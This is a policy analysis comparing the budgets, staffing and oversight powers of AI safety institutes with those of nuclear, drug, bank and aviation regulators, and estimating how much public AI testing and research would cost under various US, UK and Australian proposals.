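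The harm done by regulatory capture is hard to show. The GAO noted that weak supervision was one of many factors in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and that some analyses named capture as a potential cause. This doesn't show that fees were to blame, and the best-known recent failure of American safety regulation happened at an agency not funded by manufacturers' fees.

### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

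The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has $1.80 billion for safety oversight and certification in fiscal 2026, according to its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. Most of its operating money comes from a trust fund financed by taxes, including those on airline tickets and fuel. The safety organisation had 7,477 employees in January 2026, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, but many of them deal with airlines, pilots and mechanics. The part that certifies aircraft has $379.2 million, according to the *FY27 THUD Appropriations Letter* from AIA, the aerospace industry's trade association, which is asking Congress for at least the same amount for fiscal 2027.

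At the end of fiscal 2025, the FAA had 251 manufacturing inspectors, not counting supervisors, for 1,312 approved manufacturers, or about one for every five. Only 57 of them covered manufacturers of large transport aircraft, and the agency forecasts 53 in 2026 and 2027. Its 2027 budget request would add posts for inspecting Boeing and other manufacturers, according to Broderick's *FAA Seeks Slight Funding Boost For Modernization And Safety*. Most of the growth in the workforce plan is in inspectors for manufacturers of products other than large transport aircraft, who would increase from 194 to 249. Hiring may be difficult, since the FAA lost 424 safety inspectors of all kinds in 2025 and hired 338.

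The FAA manages with so few people partly because it has authorised 63 organisations to do certification work on its behalf. At a manufacturer, some of the people on the company's payroll check its designs against the FAA's rules. Delegation saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best. It works as long as the FAA can tell which judgements it needs to check itself.

The FAA left much of the assessment of MCAS, new flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, to Boeing's authorised employees. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. It acted on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off. During development Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far, but didn't give the FAA any certification documents explaining the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew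 about it, but key certification engineers did not. The agency also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Faulty readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

The FAA had thousands of staff and drew most of its money from taxes, yet this was not enough to prevent the failure. More engineers might have helped, but only if they had known what to examine. The agency needed a reliable way to learn about important changes and enough experts to understand them.

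A 2020 law required the FAA to oversee delegated staff more closely. The agency has since hired more certification engineers and updated its procedures, including those for dealing with managers who interfere with delegated staff's work. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, this time because of a manufacturing fault, and two years later the FAA was still testing changes to its factory oversight.

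Safety institutes could fail in a similar way. Developers choose what to tell UK AISI, so it could test one version of a model thoroughly and never hear about an important later change. Its own tests give it some protection, because it doesn't have to accept the developer's results. But for models it never sees, it depends on the developer's judgement more than the FAA depended on Boeing's.

### How the institutes compare

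The table compares the four regulators with the two main institutes. Each institute is assumed to follow five developers, which together release 40 models a year, as in the high case for testing costs. The NRC row covers only reactors, and the FAA row covers only aircraft certification.

| Body | Yearly budget or cost | Staff | Main source of money | Staff compared with what they oversee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
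| NRC, operating reactors | $412 million | 1,380 | Fees | 14 or 15 per power reactor |
| FDA, drug review | $1.76 billion | 5,153 | Fees | 43 per full application |
| OCC | $1.30 billion | 3,138 | Assessments | 2 examiners per institution, perhaps 12 per large bank |
| FAA, aircraft certification | $379 million | No separate count | Taxes | 1 manufacturing inspector per 5 manufacturers |
| UK AISI | $80 million | Over 100 technical | Taxes | 20 per developer, 2.5 per model |
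| CAISSI | $10 million | Perhaps 16 to 32 | Taxes | 3 to 6 per developer, fewer than 1 per model |

UK AISI has more technical staff per developer than the NRC has total staff per reactor, but an AI developer is a whole company with several products. The FDA has about 17 times as many staff per application as UK AISI has per model.

Shares of revenue give a different picture, though they rest on rough assumptions about what the industries earn:

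- A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its power at $50 per megawatt-hour earns about $394 million a year. The NRC's annual fee is 1.4% of that.
- If American sales of prescription drugs are about $500 billion a year, the FDA's drug review costs 0.35% of them.
- The OCC puts its own costs at $7.14 for every $100,000 of bank assets. If those assets bring in $5,000 a year, the cost is 0.14% of revenue.

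UK AISI and CAISSI together cost about $90 million a year, or 0.13% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Including other developers' revenue would make the share smaller. Relative to the industry's income, the two institutes are therefore a little cheaper than bank supervision and much cheaper than nuclear regulation.

### Where the analogies fail

The first difference is that a reactor's owner pays the NRC because it can't legally run the reactor otherwise, while a developer doesn't need an institute's permission to release a model. Charging for voluntary testing would therefore give developers a reason to skip the test. Any levy on them would need to be required by law.

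The agencies also leave much of the testing to the companies. A drug company runs its own clinical trials, usually at its own expense, and the FDA reviews the results. The $14.7 million per application therefore excludes most of the cost of finding out whether the drug works. UK AISI designs and runs its own tests, so it does some of the work a drug company would do in addition to reviewing the results.

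Licensing also relies on settled standards. NRC inspectors check a plant against its licence and a large body of technical rules. Bank examiners use a common five-point scale, and 93% of the OCC's banks had one of the top two ratings in 2025. There is no agreed score at which an AI model is safe enough to release, so a safety institute can't hire inspectors to apply one. Much of its work is still research into what to measure. The NRC, which has had decades to settle such questions, spends only about a tenth of its operating-reactor budget on research.

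Another problem with the nuclear comparison is that AI changes faster. A resident inspector can spend a year learning how a plant works and use that knowledge for six more. Some reactors run long enough to need a second licence renewal, and the NRC expects to review ten applications for one in 2027. Frontier models can appear within two weeks of each other, so an institute's staff have to keep relearning what the latest ones can do. An institute that copied the NRC's staffing per site might have enough people but still work too slowly to keep up with new models.

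Bank supervision is the closest match, because examiners follow a company continuously instead of approving one product at a time. OCC (2024) describes supervisors using examinations, monitoring and regular dialogue to form their own view of a bank. Continuous supervision would suit a developer that keeps training new models and uses some of them only internally.

A bank can't dismiss its examiners after a bad report, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can order the bank to change its practices. In fiscal 2025 the OCC took 25 formal enforcement actions against banks and imposed $450 million in penalties. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such powers, and neither do UK AISI or CAISI.

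## How much public testing and research capacity would be enough?

With $50 million to $90 million a year, an institute could probably test every major model that five frontier developers release, most lightly and about a quarter in depth. UK AISI has a budget of that size, while CAISI's is a ninth to a fifth as large. Testing unreleased models as well would cost more, and alignment research could use almost any amount of money. Members of Congress have proposed up to $100 million a year for CAISI, but the full House had not voted on any of the bills by late summer.

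### Four meanings of "enough"

People who call an institute underfunded may have quite different roles in mind for it. The table gives rough yearly costs for four such roles, using the pay rates and testing costs worked out earlier.

| What the institute does | Main assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checks developers' own safety claims | 30 staff inside five companies; at the top of the range, they also repeat one test per release | $13 million to $37 million |
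| Tests every major release for the worst risks | Low and high cases of the workload model | $12 million to $194 million |
| Tests unreleased internal models too | 60% more models | $14 million to $280 million |
| Does independent alignment research | 50 researchers and one large training experiment | $86 million or more |

Checking a developer's claims takes relatively few people, because the developer has already designed and run the tests. Thirty evaluators would cost about $13 million, half of it for managers, offices and other overheads. Repeating one of the developer's tests on each of 40 releases would add $24 million, at the high-case cost of $600,000 per test. Such checks can expose weak evidence, as METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey did, but they are much less likely to reveal a danger the developer never looked for.

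An institute that runs its own tests can look for those dangers, but a test at release comes too late to prevent harm from the company's earlier internal use of the model. Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models for every five it released between April and November 2026. If other developers are similar, covering internal models would mean testing 60% more models. Even that may be too few tests, since an internal model can change several times while employees are using it.

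Alignment research has no natural stopping point. Fifty researchers would cost $22 million with overheads, and an experiment that trained four models with 10^25 FLOP each would add $64 million. Matching OpenAI's safety team, estimated at 200 people, would cost an institute $89 million for staff, before any spending on computing.

### The sums on the table

| Proposal | Yearly sum | Period | Last known status |
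|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Fiscal 2027–2032 | Approved by committee, June 2026 |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Same | Withdrawn |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Fiscal 2027–2029 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | None | – | In committee, September 2026 |
| Kate Chaney's proposal for Australia | A$100 million ($66 million) | Not stated | One member's proposal |

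All the American sums are authorisations, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

H.R. 9363 would double CAISSI's funding to $20 million a year. FedScoop reports that it has stayed at $10 million for three years. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the proposed amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. According to Roll Call, he argued that the center would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. In July he said the right figure would be "closer to $100 million a year".

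The committee made the mismatch worse at the same meeting by adopting three amendments that gave the center more work but no more money. The House Science Committee's record shows that they added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and assessments of how far AI is automating its own development. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, both favoured a higher figure, but Babin didn't want the funding level to endanger the bill. The $20 million therefore probably reflects what the members thought they could pass as much as any estimate of the work.

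The same $100 million appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. This is the proposal for $300 million over three years that would also override state AI laws. Evaluating models is just one of the 27 duties the draft would give the center's director. Others include listing the occupations that most need AI training, studying weaknesses in chip supply chains and finding ways for the government to use AI against fraud. The center would also have to license private auditors and receive reports of safety incidents. At NIST's current cost of about $680,000 per full-time employee, $100 million would support around 147 people to do all this work.

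More money would not necessarily bring more published findings. Under the draft, the center would need a company's consent to publish information the company had given it, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. According to PolicyRisk, H.R. 9363 has similar protections that would last five years. Modern Action, a website that explains bills, notes that testing under H.R. 9363 would be voluntary and that the center would have no power to regulate.

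In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It keeps the audits but drops the $100 million. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions the center and gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary's office would have no authorised funding, no special hiring powers and very little ability to charge fees. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. The post's author expects an "unprepared, underpowered office", which seems a fair prediction given the bill's present text.

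LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the earlier draft, had been pushing for the committee to take it up that month, with new language on containing AI systems. Camden (2026), in *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, reported that a bipartisan group was still urging House leaders to act on 17 September. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

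The Senate has its own bill to put the center into law, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties reintroduced in February (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*). Its history is a reason for caution about unanimous committee votes. An earlier version got through committee in 2024 with broad industry support, but its sponsors failed to attach it to must-pass legislation (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026).

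In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities, a software trade association and AI safety groups, wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. They asked for more money for NIST and the center in 2027 but did not name a sum. According to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, the committee approved its bill for NIST's parent department by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, has also asked policymakers for more funding for the center.

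Kate Chaney argues for A$100 million a year in Australia partly on economic grounds. She says expertise would attract researchers and businesses and give Australia influence over global standards, and that a government without it may resort to heavy-handed rules. The sum would be about 0.014% of an A$735 billion federal budget, which makes it affordable but doesn't explain why the institute needs A$100 million instead of A$40 million or A$200 million. Chaney also credits UK AISI's funding for its early access to models such as Mythos. Funding probably helped, but it did not protect that access when the White House intervened in September.

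### A share of developers' spending

One way to set an institute's budget is to give it a fixed share of what developers spend. If two thirds of their computing went to development, development compute was costing Anthropic about $27 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI $33 billion. An institute would get $60 million a year from 0.1% of the combined $60 billion, or $600 million from 1%.

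The method does not determine which percentage is right. Anthropic plans to put $200 million a year into evaluation work with Accenture, about 0.5% of its total computing bill. That suggests developers could afford such a share, but it is little help in estimating what a public institute would need.

The choice of base matters nearly as much. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Five companies that only just met the spending threshold would together spend about $17 billion a year, and 0.1% of that is $17 million.

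A fixed share would also tie the budget to developers' spending rather than to the amount of testing needed. If that spending quadrupled in a year, an institute with $60 million would get $240 million, even though the number of models to test might hardly have changed.

### The testing workload

The workload model is less arbitrary because it starts from the tests. Its high case assumes deep tests of all 40 releases, but no sensible institute would test every minor update as thoroughly as a big advance.

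If an institute tested 30 of the 40 releases at the low-case cost of $184,000 each and the other ten at the high-case cost of $3.6 million each, the tests would cost $41.5 million. Fixed costs for test development, laboratory trials and research would add $10 million to $50 million, bringing the total to between $52 million and $92 million.

This estimate is the most useful, although several of its inputs are guesses. It also assumes that staff can pick the ten releases that deserve close attention, but a light test might miss the signs that a model needs a deep one. It covers only tests that institutes already know how to run, so a new kind of risk would add to the cost.

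### Ratios from other industries

Applying other regulators' ratios to AI gives answers that differ by a factor of nearly forty:

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has perhaps 12 examiners for each large bank. The same number for each of five developers would be 60 people, or $25 million a year at its average cost per employee.
- Nuclear oversight costs $4.3 million per reactor. At that rate, 40 models would cost $172 million.
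- Drug review costs $14.7 million per application, which would be $588 million for 40 models.
- As shares of revenue, bank supervision costs about 0.14%, drug review 0.35% and the annual nuclear fee 1.4%. Applied to Anthropic's $68 billion alone, these shares give $95 million, $238 million and $950 million.

Much of the difference comes from whether the ratio counts companies, products or revenue. There is no obvious reason to treat a model as equivalent to a reactor or a drug application. Bank supervision is the closest match and gives the lowest figures, $25 million and $95 million, but those budgets leave little money for research into what to measure, which an institute needs.

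### The results side by side

| Method | Low | High | What separates low from high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of developers' spending | $60 million | $600 million | 0.1% or 1% of two companies' development compute |
| Testing workload | $12 million | $194 million | Few light tests or many deep ones |
| Other industries | $25 million | $950 million | Bank examiners per company or nuclear fees as a share of revenue |

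The three ranges overlap between $60 million and $194 million, but this is weak evidence because the lower end of the overlap depends on an arbitrary 0.1%. The workload estimate of $52 million to $92 million deserves more weight because an institute could measure and correct each of its inputs after a year of keeping records.

UK AISI's planned $80 million falls within that range. It also pays for grants, policy advice and research beyond what the estimate allows, so the institute may still have to choose between testing and research. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 would cover the low case, which CAISI's current $10 million does not, and would leave $8 million for everything else in the bill. With $100 million, CAISI could run a mix of light and deep tests if most of the money didn't go to its other duties.

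### A large public institute

A public institute can do work that nobody would pay a private auditor to do. For example, it can test a Chinese model that anyone can download, and it can use classified information about weapons to decide what to test for. It can also run the same tests on every company's models and compare the results.

The scale of the possible harm is another argument for generous funding. The Great American AI Act draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An institute that costs $100 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. For a $1 billion disaster, it would have to lower the chance by ten percentage points, which is much less believable. The argument therefore depends on how likely the worst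 disasters are and how much testing lowers that likelihood, and nobody has good estimates of either.

A sudden increase would also be hard to spend well. CAISSI probably has 16 to 32 staff and would need to grow to nearly 150. UK AISI took about two years to reach 100 technical staff, even though it had a director and paid more than most of the civil service. The draft allows the center to keep unspent money for later years, which would reduce the pressure to hire quickly, but this would not fill the vacant director post or end the center's silence since the summer.

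### A small body that checks private auditors

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would greatly expand on that idea, according to *A view from DC*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An auditor would submit its proposed methods to CAISSI, which could license it only if the methods were adequate and the auditor was independent of the AI industry. Each developer with more than $500 million in revenue would hire a licensed auditor to check its work twice a year. The auditor would be entitled to unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to disclose any limits the company imposed.

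The auditor would report to the center and recommend corrections. The company would then have 30 days to say what it planned to do, and the auditor would give a signed opinion on whether the plan was enough. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell the center. The center could order extra audits, for example to reproduce a result, and would have to revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected.

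This arrangement would put scarce public experts where they might have the most effect. Private firms could pay the salaries that governments can't, and developers would bear the cost. Thirty auditors paid as much as Anthropic's average employee would cost $38 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on computing in eight hours. The auditors would also have a legal right to see a company's records, which UK AISI does not have.

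The public side could be fairly cheap. Five developers audited twice a year would produce ten reports:

- Four people spending six weeks on each report would cost $2.4 million, at $10,000 a week.
- Repeating one test per report would cost $6 million.
- Twenty more staff for licensing, rules and incident reports would cost about $9 million.

The total is $17 million, close to the $20 million in H.R. 9363. However, that bill doesn't create an audit system, and the FRONTIER Act, which does, has no authorised funding.

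The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so a strict firm may lose business to a lenient one. Licensing should limit this, and the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether auditors were still independent. But a licensing body also needs enough skill to recognise a bad audit. A body that read reports but never tested a model itself could easily miss an important change, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

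Auditors would also lack a clear standard to apply, whereas financial auditors have detailed accounting rules. Under the draft, AI auditors would have to judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions because they value a new medicine differently or assign different odds to a disaster.

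The two federal proposals could also cover too few models. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less. Anthropic would still have to comply as a company if any of its models exceeded that threshold, but it would not have to publish safety reports for the models below it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The act's ban on new state duties also targets laws such as the one in Illinois, so it could displace state audits before the federal office was ready to oversee federal ones.

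### Sharing the work among allies

Allied institutes could avoid paying for the same tests several times by dividing the risk areas among themselves. Deep tests of 40 models in six risk areas cost $144 million, so five institutes that each ran the full set would spend $720 million. If only one institute tested each area, the cost would be $24 million per area. On A$100 million (about $66 million) a year, Australia could take two areas and have $18 million left for building tests and other fixed costs. Its present $5 million would not cover deep tests in even one area, but it would cover light tests, which cost $1.8 million per area for all 40 models.

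Some groundwork for international cooperation already exists. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart, and in June it published a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI. Many institutes also share its Inspect software.

Governments may be reluctant to rely on each other for weapons-related tests, though, because these often draw on secrets. Also, if only one institute covered each risk area, nobody else would be there to catch its mistakes. The alliance would need to pay for some duplication, perhaps by having a second institute repeat a tenth of the tests, which would add about $14 million to the $144 million.

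Access is a bigger obstacle than cost. In September, the White House interrupted UK AISI's access to new models. If Britain had been testing on behalf of Australia and Germany at the time, all three would have lost early results. An agreement to share work would be more dependable if the American government signed it and committed to keeping access open.

### A levy on developers

A levy would make developers pay for public scrutiny. The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISSI charge licensed auditors and large frontier developers fees, up to the cost of its work. The fees would go into a separate fund that the center could spend without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money each year.

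Raising $100 million equally from five developers would mean charging each $20 million. Anthropic spends that much on computing in less than four and a half hours. For a developer that had just reached the draft's $500 million revenue threshold, it would be 4% of revenue, so the fee would have to rise with the developer's size. A charge based on revenue or computing would be easy to calculate. Part of it could depend on the number of models a company trains, because that is more closely tied to the amount of testing work.

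Such a fund would let an institute's budget grow without a fight over taxes and protect testing in a year when Congress failed to agree on a budget. Political leaders would still appoint the institute's director, so the fund would not protect the institute from them.

Paying the levy would give developers some influence over the center. The draft's section on the center expires after three years, so the center would soon need it renewed, and the companies it tests would lobby over the terms. Drug regulation has the same problem every five years. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a minimum amount of public funding, as it does for the FDA, and by authorizing the fee for longer. A levy can be combined with any of the other arrangements because it doesn't determine who does the testing.

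### Would more testing make up for weak safety methods?

In a letter UK AISI published on 30 November 2026, its directors warned the Prime Minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They also thought AI could start improving itself without human involvement sooner than they had recently expected. They believed that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them on the current course, though they were highly uncertain about this. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted an international agreement at the G-20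 summit Britain will host in 2027. His principles for the agreement include independent verification of AI development.

The warning was about the methods for making models safe. A test can show that one of these methods has failed without providing a better one. A year earlier, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the scientific assessment for which UK AISI provides the secretariat, had also found that it was often unclear how well existing measures prevent harm.

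Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show a model has at least a certain ability, but can't show that it has no more than that. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. But UK AISI's hacking tests support their argument, since all ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit. A larger budget would have paid for a higher limit, and perhaps produced a higher score, but it wouldn't have shown where the improvement would stop.

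More money would still help with some of the weaknesses. It could pay for more attempts at each task, more realistic simulations and staff to read the records of what agents did. Institutes could also find out sooner which safety methods stop working as models improve, so that researchers can try to fix them. These gains get smaller as the budget grows. Once an institute can test the important releases properly, another $20 million would probably do more good if spent on research into controlling and understanding models than on more testing. Even that research might not produce adequate methods before developers build the systems that need them.

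If the methods aren't ready in time, the only option left is to delay or restrict a model. An institute's findings matter only if somebody can act on them, and UK AISI cannot stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the Secretary would have to justify it if the company asked for a hearing. A deep test takes several weeks, so the government would need people who already knew the model and could start work the same day.
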